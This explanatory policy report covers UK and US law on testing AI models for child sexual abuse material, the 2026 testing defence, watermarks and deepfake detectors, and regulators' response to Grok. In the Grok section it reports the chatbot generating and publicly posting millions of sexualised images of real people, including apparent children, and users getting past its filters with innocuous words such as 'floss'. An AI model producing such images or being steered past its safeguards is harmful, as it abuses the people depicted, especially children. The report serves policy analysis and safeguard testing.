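Testers can check whether an image editor will undress consenting adults in photos, but they cannot run the equivalent test with images of children. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if the child depicted never existed, so a tester who gets a model to produce it has probably committed an offence.

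Parliament gave ministers a power in 2026 to exempt chosen testers from these laws. Ministers do not appear to have used it by December.

### Why the usual test is a crime

When an image model fails to refuse requests about cyberattacks, testers would study the failures, send them to the company's engineers and repeat the test after the repair. But if a developer tested a new model with 1,000 requests for CSAM and it refused 997, the three failures would be illegal images. Making them, keeping them as evidence and sending them to the engineers could each be a separate offence.

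AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes creating or possessing CSAM as "illegal in all contexts", which is slightly too strong because the law already contains a few defences, including one for the intelligence agencies. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says more carefully that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". Even with these defences, few company lawyers would approve a test that might have to be defended at a criminal trial.

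Developers therefore cannot tell when a safeguard has failed or whether a fix has worked. According to AISI, most have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. AISI's criminal misuse team faces the same obstacle, since no existing legal defence mentions AISI. DIGIT points out that charities that remove CSAM from the internet can act only after somebody has made it.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that no standard dataset exists for evaluating models on this risk, because so few people may lawfully hold the material. For the same reason, most organisations cannot train a filter on real examples. They have to guess what offenders ask for, and may guess badly.

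### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

Most British figures on the problem come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed. News reports often mix together IWF figures that count different things.

| What the IWF counted | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reports confirmed as CSAM or linked to it, whether or not AI was involved | 311,610 | 2025 |
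| AI-generated images and videos that it assessed | More than 15,000 | 2024 and 2025 together |
| AI-generated videos | 3,443 | 2025 |
| AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum | 3,512 | One month |

A report can lead to a page with one picture or hundreds, so dividing the second row by the first would not give AI's share of the problem. DIGIT also cites 426 "pieces" removed between January and October 2025, twice as many as a year earlier, but does not define a piece. The number is far below the year's count of videos, so it probably refers to reports.

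According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the number of AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse rose by 26,385% in a year. That percentage implies that the IWF found only 13 in 2024, so it mostly reflects how rare such videos had been. The IWF found 3,443 in 2025, an alarming number in itself, and placed 65% of them in Category A, the most serious legal category.

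These figures cover only what analysts found. They may rise because offenders make more material or because the IWF gets better at finding it, and they do not show which models produced it. AISI adds that the large number of generated images makes policing harder, because officers must work out which pictures show a real child in danger.

### A crime of possessing the tool

It was already illegal in Britain to use AI to make CSAM, but the models adapted for this purpose were not themselves illegal. Offenders adapt ordinary image models to produce abuse images and sell the results to each other. The IWF found one web page with links to models made to depict 128 different known victims.

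The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". This is anything "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse (CSA) images, and can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent, the director is also guilty.

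The words "made or adapted" leave out most commercial models. A general image model that can produce CSAM because its safeguards are weak was not made for that purpose. The factsheet confirms that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models other people misuse. The offence therefore puts no pressure on ordinary developers to find out what their models can do.

A person accused of the offence can rely on several defences. Each requires them to prove one of the following:

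- They received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- They did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was.
- They acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.
- They belonged to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ and were carrying out that agency's functions.
- They worked for Ofcom, or assisted it, in its online safety work.

The first defence applies only to possession, and the second to possession or supply. The other three also cover making a generator, so an Ofcom specialist could build one to study it.

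The Act treats tools for making fake intimate images of adults differently. Making or supplying one is an offence with a maximum sentence of three years, but possessing one is not. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the accused had made or supplied the tool for that use. The accused has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without consent, which gives companies a good reason to test their safeguards and keep the results.

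That offence took effect on 29 June 2026, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance in October. The offence for child abuse image generators still had no start date in late August. So for at least part of 2026, police could charge the maker of an app that digitally undressed adults with a specific offence, but the more serious offence was not yet in force.

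### Ministers' power to authorise testers

An early version of the bill would have let ministers authorise tests of CSAM generators. In November 2025 the government replaced this power with a broader "technology testing defence". It argued that the defence would let developers identify weaknesses in their models and "design out harmful outputs", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

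The Act does not itself protect any tester. It gives a minister the power to create the defence, and several things have to happen before anyone can rely on it:

1. The minister drafts regulations, consulting the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on matters within their responsibility.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. The minister authorises a particular person or organisation and sets conditions. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations.
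4. The tester examines the technology within those conditions.

The regulations may allow the minister to charge testers a fee and to suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The memorandum justifies this by citing the sensitivity of the material and the seriousness of the offences that testers would otherwise commit. A fee could be a problem for a small charity, though the Act limits fees to recovering the government's costs.

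AISI expects ministers to authorise "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. It is working with the Home Office on the conditions, which should prevent images from leaking, set limits on the tests and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

#### Which material the defence can cover

The government widened the defence beyond CSAM because testers of other illegal material had similar legal problems. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that this would improve protection for adults, particularly women, and for girls. The Act's list of offences covers:

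- indecent photographs of children, and generated images that look like photographs
- other prohibited images of children, such as drawings
- possession of a CSA image-generator
- intimate images of adults created or shared without their consent
- extreme pornography, and pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation
- written advice on abusing children.

Testers could therefore examine a chatbot that gives advice on grooming as well as a model that makes pictures. Oddly, the list of offences covered by the testing defence leaves out at least one, the Act's new offence for realistic pornography in which someone is, or pretends to be, under 16. Other offences on the list would cover many such images, and ministers can add to the list by regulation.

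#### Whether AISI needs authorisation

AISI probably needs authorisation. The generator offence has special defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies, but AISI is not part of either. The memorandum also states that the minister may authorise someone in "the Home Office or other government department". Such authorisation would have little point if civil servants were already exempt, although the memorandum does not mention AISI by name.

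AISI staff might also be able to defend possessing a generator by arguing that they were preventing crime or assisting Ofcom with its online safety work. Running the generator is riskier, because each image would fall under older laws with their own defences. An authorisation could cover both the tool and its output, so staff would know their legal position before they began.

AISI is in the slightly awkward position of helping to design conditions that it may later have to obey. But no one else in government seems likely to do the job better than the Home Office, which understands the crime, and AISI, which knows how to test models.

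#### What was in force

| Measure | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Power to create the testing defence | In force from 29 June |
| Regulations creating the defence | Apparently none by December |
| Offence of making, possessing or supplying a CSA image-generator | Not in force in late August |
| Offence of making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images of adults | In force from 29 June |

DIGIT reported that the government had "approved" charities and technology firms to test AI systems when it had only proposed the amendment. A year later the power existed, but a charity that began testing because of such a report could still have faced prosecution.

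Even a working defence would only permit tests, not require them, so a developer that preferred not to know what its model can do could decline to apply for authorisation. The Act also does not require a company to fix a model that fails, although the minister might make this a condition of authorisation. The EU's ban goes further in this respect, because it penalises inadequate safeguards.

### The position in the United States

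American testers face a similar obstacle. Kale and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the child safety organisation Thorn, write that prompting a model for CSAM "violates US law". On that view, a tester breaks the law by making the request, even if the model refuses.

CAISI's agreements with developers do not solve this, because a company can waive its own terms of service but not the criminal law.

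The British defence would not solve the problem either, because it covers only offences under UK law. An American company with British authorisation would still have to consider what its staff in California could lawfully do. It might have to run the whole test in Britain and send only the numerical results back to the United States.

### The protocol from AISI and Thorn

In December 2025, while the bill was still in Parliament, AISI and Thorn (2025) published a safety protocol on CSAM for companies that develop AI models and tools, and for hosting platforms and other intermediaries that make models available. Intermediaries matter because an open-weight model may reach most of its users through a website whose operator had no part in building it.

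The protocol covers a model's life from training to the moderation of what people make with it:

- **Building:** Developers should design a model so that users cannot easily prompt it, or adapt it, to produce CSAM.
- **Hosting and release:** Platforms should control access to models and monitor them for misuse.
- **After misuse:** Platforms should have a process for responding when they find it.

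It also identifies unsolved problems, including how to detect CSAM reliably in training data, which may contain far more pictures than people could check, and how to detect it in a model's output.

AISI hopes the protocol will become an industry baseline, and Thorn wants technical standards that outside auditors can check. For now, the protocol is advice that AISI "encourages" organisations to adopt. It may be useful to responsible companies, but websites that make money from abusive models will ignore it.

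Ministers could make compulsory rules under another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets them extend the Online Safety Act to services that generate content with AI. They could require those services to reduce the risk of illegal output and to report generated CSAM, and could let Ofcom fine services that fail to do so. The minister must report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026, unless draft regulations appear first. Such rules could turn parts of the protocol into legal duties, but the 2026 Act does not mention the protocol or require ministers to make any rules.

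### Assessing a model without making images

Developers can learn something about a model without authorisation by examining its training data, testing its safeguards separately or studying its internal workings. Kale and colleagues review these methods in a list of 15 open problems in child safety. None of the methods yet shows whether a given model can produce CSAM.

#### Checking the training data

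A developer can search the training data for known abuse images and remove them. Studies of other kinds of harmful content have found that filtering data can reduce a model's harmful abilities, so this is worth doing. But detection tools miss some images, and no one knows how much a developer must remove before the model can no longer generate abuse imagery.

Image models can also combine things they learned separately. A model that has never seen a zebra might draw a passable one if it has learned about horses and stripes. Clean training data therefore doesn't guarantee a safe model. Researchers are looking for designs that would stop a model from combining certain subjects, but they cannot fully test these designs on imagery that is illegal to make.

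#### Using a lawful substitute

Researchers can use harmless pictures to study how thoroughly training data must be cleaned to stop a model from drawing something. For example, they could remove 90%, 99% and then all of the zebras from a set of training pictures, train a model on each version and see which models can still draw a zebra. This experiment is legal, and anyone can repeat it.

Results for zebras may not hold for CSAM. A method might work well on one subject and badly on another, and the researchers could not lawfully test this on CSAM. Tests on substitute subjects are good evidence for choosing between two safeguards, but weaker evidence that either is good enough.

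#### Testing the filter alone

Many services have a filter that reads each request before the image model receives it. A developer can test this filter with the image model disconnected, so that no images can be generated. The test would measure the filter's refusal rate, but not what the model would do with a request the filter missed. There is also no public benchmark for comparing different companies' filters.

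#### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a model can do by studying its parameters instead of its output. In principle, an auditor using these methods could find the parts of a model that would help produce an abuse image, without generating one. Kale and colleagues describe this use as unexplored.

Other methods start from models that investigators already know to be abusive. A hosting platform can use a hash, a short code calculated from a file, to recognise an exact copy of such a model without running it, but not a slightly different version. Researchers can also compare a suspicious model with the one it came from, if they know which model that was, but this technique is not well developed for image generators.

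Kale and colleagues call for more work on "image-free auditing" of this kind. It would be valuable even if ministers authorised testers, because viewing abuse images can cause lasting psychological harm, including post-traumatic stress disorder, whether or not the viewing is authorised. Authorised testing could help improve image-free methods. If a small group of testers measured what a model produced, researchers could compare the results with the predictions from filters, substitutes and internal analysis. Without this comparison, it is hard to know which indirect method to trust.

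### Models that are already public

AISI concedes that checks before release "alone cannot fully prevent misuse". It is particularly concerned about open-weight models, which offenders can run and modify on their own computers.

Kale and colleagues consider methods for making a model resist harmful retraining, such as designs that cause it to stop working properly if someone tries. These methods are at an early stage. Developing them often involves training on material that researchers cannot legally possess, so the law hampers this work as well as testing.

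AISI is therefore also studying how offenders obtain models and exchange the results, to find other points at which someone could intervene. Hosting platforms are an obvious one. Under the new generator offence, an internet service that unknowingly stores a user's abusive model is protected only if it promptly removes the model or blocks access to it after learning what it is. This should encourage platforms to act on warnings from the police or the IWF, but it gives them less reason to search for abusive models themselves. Thousands of models, apps and services appear every day, so many will escape notice.

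Once an offender has downloaded a model, the only remedy left is a police investigation. When the generator offence comes into force, officers who find an adapted model on a suspect's computer will be able to charge the suspect for the model alone, even if the suspect has deleted every image it made.

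## What institutes can establish about watermarks, provenance data and detectors

No criminal law prevents an institute from testing a watermark. It can generate a thousand harmless pictures, watermark them, compress them and count how many watermarks a detector still finds. It can test provenance data and other detectors in much the same way.

Watermarks, provenance data and detectors are mainly for dealing with content that deceives people. A valid signature or watermark can be good evidence of where an item came from, but a missing one shows very little about its origin. Detectors that work without either make too many mistakes for their results to be proof by themselves.

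### Signed provenance data

A photograph's provenance data is usually stored in the same file and may give the time, the camera and any later edits. Anyone can alter an ordinary record, so some cameras and editing programs add a digital signature, which works in three steps:

1. Software calculates a short code from the picture and its record. A change to either would produce a different code.
2. The signer's device uses a secret key to sign the code.
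3. The recipient's software checks the signature with a matching public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, vouches that the key belongs to the named signer.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a widely known specification for doing this with images, audio and video.

A valid signature shows that a particular signer endorsed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the record is true. NIST points out that a camera may sign a photograph that its own AI has already modified. A correctly signed picture of a flood can also mislead people if someone posts it with the name of the wrong town.

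A photograph's provenance record is often missing. Many platforms strip at least part of it from uploaded files to protect privacy, because it can reveal where the photographer was standing. Freelancers and eyewitnesses may never have had signing tools. Until most genuine photographs carry signed records, investigators can conclude very little from the lack of one.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the file loses its provenance data. Some watermarks are visible, such as a logo across a stock photograph. Hidden ones change the content too slightly for people to notice, for example by altering the balance of fine and coarse detail in an image.

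Text watermarks rely on statistical patterns in word choice. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, usually choosing among several reasonable candidates. In one common method, software sorts the candidates into a "green" and a "red" list at each step and makes the model more likely to choose from the green one. Readers notice nothing odd, but a detector that can reconstruct the lists can count the green words.

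Suppose half of all candidate words are green. A person who knew nothing about the lists would use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, and would reach 140 by luck less than once in ten million texts. In a 20-word text, the same proportion (14 green words) would occur by luck about 6% of the time. Short messages are therefore hard to watermark reliably. Texts with only one sensible wording, such as the answer to "1 + 1 =", are also hard to watermark reliably.

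A watermark is good but not conclusive evidence that a particular company's system produced an item. NIST reports that researchers have removed most current kinds of watermark and forged many of them, so a forged one could appear on an image that the company's model never made. An item without a watermark may be genuine, may have lost its mark, or may come from a model whose operator never added one.

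Watermark designers also have to compromise. Repeating a watermark throughout an image makes it harder to lose but leaves less room for other information. Keeping the detection method secret makes forgery harder, but everyone then has to ask the owner to check an item. If companies use different schemes, a journalist may need a separate detector for each.

### Detectors that need no mark

Other detectors look for traces that generation leaves in the content. They might check whether reflections match the lighting, or whether an image has the noise pattern of a real camera sensor. Text detectors often measure how predictable the wording is. Developers train most detectors on labelled examples. The trained detector gives each new item a score, and the user chooses the score above which an item counts as generated.

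These detectors can work without the cooperation of the person who made the content, which helps against fraudsters. But they tend to do best on output from the generators they were trained on. NIST cites a 2023 study in which detectors correctly classified only 61% to 70% of images from other generators. Text detectors also wrongly flag English writing as AI-generated more often when the writer is not a native speaker. Participants in a 2024 study did little better than chance at telling AI-generated images, audio and video from real ones, so people are not a dependable backup.

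Some items have no clear right answer, such as a real photograph in which AI has replaced one object.

### The American guidance of 2024

The US AI Safety Institute announced NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* on 20 November 2024 as its first guidance on the subject, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The document mostly surveys techniques, but NIST also gives some practical advice. It suggests combining a watermark that is likely to survive sharing with a signed record that carries more detail. For election security and investigations of sexual abuse imagery, it advises using several layers of checks. It also advises testing detectors on the kind of material they will be used on, including output from unfamiliar generators.

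NIST also warns that showing people provenance data can backfire. In one study, when viewers learned that an item's record was incomplete or falsified, they trusted even honest material less than when they saw no record.

NIST's guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum standard for watermarks or detectors. NIST still listed it among its publications in 2026, after President Trump had revoked the executive order that prompted it. Its explanations of how the techniques work are still useful, but its performance figures are less so because they stop in 2024 and image generators have improved a great deal since.

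### What newer tests have found

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory began a test of text detectors in April 2024. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which some teams built systems that summarised about 25 news articles in no more than 250 words, and others built detectors to tell those summaries from human-written ones. Of the 172 organisations and other entrants that registered, 14 organisations took part. The last of three rounds used 1,503 generated summaries and 180 human-written ones.

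The main measure was the "area under the curve" (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated item higher than a randomly chosen human-made one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Detector results varied widely. In the final round, one detector had an AUC of about 0.997 against each of 26 generator entries, while another had an AUC of 0.008 against one generator, meaning it nearly always rated the human summaries as more likely to be AI-generated. Detectors generally improved from round to round, though the test material changed and five of the 11 original detector teams had dropped out by the end.

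A detector can have a high AUC and still give misleading scores. One that gave every human text 0.8 and every generated text 0.9 would have a perfect AUC, but anyone who read 0.8 as an 80% probability would conclude that every human text was probably generated. Iyer and colleagues therefore also measured how far the scores were from the truth. They tested only news summaries, each written entirely by a human or entirely generated, so the results may not apply to an essay that a student wrote and a chatbot polished.

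Detectors have done much worse on images, audio and video from the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones, but not as well as forensic analysts.

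Newer fakes are also harder to detect. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models on 10,866 generated images from 2023 to 2025, and on genuine images from the same years. The share of generated images they detected fell over those years, while their false alarms stayed fairly stable.

Even these tests may be too easy. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) points out that many standard tests use clean files straight from the generator, although people often see compressed copies and screenshots. *AIGI-26* (November 2026), a benchmark that includes 12 generators from 2026, argues that existing tests still do not adequately measure how well detectors identify the newest images.

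NIST has more tests planned or under way, but does not appear to have published results from any of them yet. It scheduled new challenges for text and image watermarks to launch in October 2026, with images and audio to follow. In the text challenge of its *GenAI* programme, detectors must also predict what proportion of the public would believe a text's main message, which is closer to measuring harm than identifying who wrote it. A deepfake evaluation in the same programme will use the faces of people who do not exist, which avoids making fakes of real people.

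### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 1% are generated. Its detector catches 95% of the generated items and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 generated items and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

Most of the flags fall on genuine items because they outnumber generated items 99 to 1. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The table shows what happens with fewer false alarms, or with a larger share of generated items.

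| Generated items among 10,000 | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 95 | About 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

In the first case, an authority that must prove an item is generated could not rely on a flag. Civil courts in many countries require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require much stronger proof. A flagged item has only a 16% chance of being generated, so it is probably genuine. The flag is useful for deciding what to investigate, because officials could examine 590 items instead of 10,000 and still find 95 of the 100 generated ones.

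If about half the items people report are AI-generated, the last row may be closer to the position of an authority that acts on complaints. But the authority would need evidence for that proportion, and the accused could fairly challenge it.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the first case, if two equally good detectors made entirely independent errors, about 78% of the items that both flagged would be AI-generated. In practice, both might well wrongly flag the same blurry photograph.

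The authority would also need to know the false-alarm rate precisely, which takes a large test. If a detector made no mistakes on the 180 human summaries in NIST's study, its actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.7%. At that rate it would wrongly flag more than 160 of the platform's 9,900 genuine items, and most of its flags would be wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to watermark detectors, although a good one may have a far lower false-alarm rate. To prove a case, investigators would still want other evidence, such as the original file or the AI company's records of what a user generated.

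### A benchmark for forensic examiners

Police laboratories and courts have little independent evidence about which deepfake detectors to trust. Guan, Zhang and Horan (2024) presented NIST's early work on this problem in *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*. They tested two image detectors trained on images from older generators. One performed poorly on images from newer generators, while the other performed well.

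The voluntary benchmark in the AI Action Plan comes from this programme. The plan also recommended that NIST consider a formal guideline. In March 2026, NIST said its goal was a "courtroom ready" benchmark that would validate the reliability of detection tools. It planned to release a first kit of data, tools and a scoring system that September.

By August the kit had become more of a training exercise. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes it as an educational sample and not "a rigid, final test". The kit will contain genuine and manipulated media, scoring software and a technical guide, so that examiners can learn to build tests for their own agencies. NIST had not yet published its planned request for information about the tools examiners use, and still described its guidelines as future work.

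Laboratories have good reason to test detectors on their own material. A single national score would soon be out of date, and a laboratory that handles poor surveillance footage needs a different test from one that handles social media clips. NIST also wants examiners to repeat their tests after software updates and as new kinds of fake appear. The drawback is that two agencies could test the same detector on different material and give different error rates in court.

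### Measuring a technique and requiring it

An institute might establish that a watermark survives ordinary compression in 98% of images, with one false alarm in 100,000, and publish this beside the results for rival watermarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes calls for standardised tests of this kind in its joint agenda. But an institute could not make a company add the watermark, a platform keep provenance data in uploaded files, or a developer share its detector.

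Those duties require a law, such as the EU's marking rules or Korea's labelling rules. Officials who enforce a marking law can avoid much of the base-rate problem. They can make a thousand images with a company's own app, so that nobody can dispute where the images came from, and count how many carry a readable mark. An institute could design this test or run it for them.

Institutes can measure how accurate a technique is, but whether it is accurate enough depends on how people will use the result. NIST makes this point about catching 80% of generated items with a 1% false-alarm rate. A newsroom might accept those figures for choosing which pictures to check, but a school should not expel a student on the basis of such a result. Lawmakers have to decide which errors are acceptable, though an institute can at least warn them against requiring something that does not work, such as reliable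 watermarking of a 20-word text message.

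## What online safety and privacy regulators could do about Grok

In the last week of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok's account posted the resulting images in reply to the requests, so people could tell without a detector that AI had made them.

Regulators still struggled to deal with the images, because each had power over only part of the episode. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, could investigate how the images spread on X but not how the separate Grok app made them. Privacy regulators could examine both. Canada's privacy regulator found a breach of the law within five months, but it cannot fine anyone. The British and Irish privacy regulators can impose very large fines, but neither appears to have decided its case by December 2026.

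### Three versions of Grok

xAI, which develops Grok, belongs to the same corporate group as X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways of using the chatbot. The way people used it affected which laws applied.

| Version | Who runs it | Who can see the pictures |
|---|---|---|
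| The @Grok account, which replies in threads on X | xAI | Anyone who can see the thread |
| Grok on X, a chatbot built into the platform | X | The user, and anyone who has the link |
| Standalone Grok, an app and website | xAI | The user, and anyone who has the link |

The @Grok account became able to edit pictures in about April 2025. That July, xAI introduced a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and post it on X. The model was about five months old when the trouble began, but the button made it much easier to use on a stranger's photograph.

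Some users got past the filters with harmless-looking words such as "floss". X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January xAI blocked the @Grok account from carrying out such requests and limited its image tools to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the other two versions on 14 January.

### How many images Grok posted

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, which estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X in that period, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

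According to the CCDH results in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, or 65%, and scaled that up to a total of 3,002,712. The estimate for children comes from only 101 images in the sample. Because of sampling error, the true total for children could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH classified every image correctly.

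A bigger difficulty is that CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as "sexualised", and many such pictures would be legal. CCDH also did not estimate how many of the images were made without the consent of the people shown, as an AFP article on SpaceDaily pointed out. The figure of 3 million therefore does not show how many crimes or victims there were.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gave a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women posted by Grok in nine days, or 41% of everything it posted. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand, according to the reprint in The Nightly's *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. The two estimates are compatible because CCDH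 also counted men and children and covered two more days.

The restrictions made a visible difference on X. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of about 20,000 images from late December. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share was below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But AI Forensics also reported that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures than the version on X.

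Removing the existing images took longer. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, and direct links to some images worked even after X removed the posts (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

All these figures cover public posts. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count the harmful images people had made with standalone Grok.

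### Ofcom's case against X

The Online Safety Act applies mainly to services where users share content with each other, to search engines and to services that publish pornography. X is in the first group, so it must assess the risk of illegal content appearing, take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds, including intimate image abuse and CSAM, and quickly remove illegal content that it learns about. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that a harmful picture on social media is treated the same way whether a person or an AI system made it.

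Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases of continuing failure, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom (2026) called blocking a significant step that it was unlikely to take routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression.

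It contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. A week later it began sending X legally binding demands for information.

Ofcom is investigating X's systems, so a large number of illegal pictures would not be enough by itself to prove a breach. Ofcom has to show that X assessed the risks badly or did too little about them. The Act requires a new risk assessment before a significant change to a service, so one obvious question is whether X did one before the "Edit Image" button appeared. The Canadian investigation gives some reason to doubt it, because it found that X did not update its privacy assessment to cover the July 2025 image model until March 2026. That was a different kind of assessment under a different law, but X may have left a similar gap in the one that Ofcom is examining.

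Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the case as of 14 October, nine months after it opened. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. After X fixed the fault, Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to children, without making a finding, so that it could concentrate on illegal content.

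The main investigation was still open. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case and give X a chance to respond before a final decision. It planned another update before the end of the year, but a final decision in 2026 looked unlikely.

This is slow compared with the spread of the pictures, although Ofcom had warned in February that such cases typically take months. A hurried decision against a company with X's resources might not survive an appeal. Ofcom may also have helped before any decision, because xAI extended its block two days after the formal investigation began. But Ofcom's influence can't be separated from everyone else's. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes several governments demanding data or threatening to suspend X and Grok around the same time.

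### Why Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok

According to Ofcom's February statement, the Online Safety Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if it meets three conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users.
- The chatbot does not search several websites or databases to answer them.
- It cannot generate pornography.

Even if the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces. If someone asks standalone Grok to undress a colleague in a photo and keeps the result, the Act's duties on illegal content do not apply, because nobody has shared the picture and no search engine has found it. Ofcom concluded that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok.

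The duty covers content that users share with each other. A user of standalone Grok can send someone else a link to a picture, so Ofcom might argue that the duty applies. But this argument would at best cover the shared pictures, and would not help the colleague whose picture stayed on one man's phone.

If standalone Grok publishes pornography, xAI must check users' ages to keep children from seeing it. In February, Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI's compliance with this rule. Under the Act, Ofcom might therefore be able to penalise xAI for letting a 15-year-old see a pornographic fake of a real woman, but not for making the fake.

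Police also faced a gap in the law. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-generated one, was already a crime in January, but creating such an image of an adult, or asking someone to create it, became a crime only on 6 February. A user who made one of an adult during the peak weeks and did not share it had therefore probably not committed the creation offence.

### What the power to regulate chatbots changes

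The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which provides for the testing defence, also lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services such as standalone Grok. But the Act "only lays the groundwork", according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), and Ofcom gains no power over these services until ministers make regulations.

On 8 December 2026, UK ministers opened a seven-week consultation on bringing more chatbots under the Online Safety Act (DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)). The proposals would cover one-to-one chatbots, coding tools, and tools that generate images and other media, and Ofcom would enforce the rules, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). The consultation closes in late January 2027, more than a year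 after the Grok episode.

If the regulations follow the proposals, Ofcom could ask xAI the same questions about standalone Grok that it is now asking X. Even if users never shared the images they made, it could ask whether the company assessed the risk of illegal images and took adequate steps to prevent them. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* expects penalties of up to 10% of global revenue, but notes that the power is limited to illegal conduct. It would not cover a humiliating fake that breaks no law.

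A further, practical objection came from Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons, who argued that chatbots would probably need their own rules, which would complicate an Act he already considered too prescriptive. His objection is reasonable, because the existing duties suit posts better than private conversations. Removing a picture quickly is useful when it is on a public page, but achieves little once a chatbot has shown it to its only viewer. The rules would therefore have to focus on stopping chatbots from generating such pictures, which would bring them much closer to the safeguard tests that AISI runs.

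Rules on the spread of images are also getting stricter. The Crime and Policing Act adds a duty to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, and Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks to put in place measures against intimate images and deepfakes. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, laid further measures before Parliament in November. These measures recommend that platforms use hash matching to find known images and ban users who generate child abuse content.

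Hash matching would have helped remove repeated copies of Grok's images, but it could not have detected new ones. The new codes also recommend technology that looks for previously unidentified CSAM, which fits this case better if it is accurate enough.

### Why privacy law covers more

A recognisable picture of a person is information about that person, even if it shows something that never happened. On this basis, the Canadian commissioner concluded that Grok's deepfakes of real people were those people's personal information. Privacy law therefore applied to the companies that processed it.

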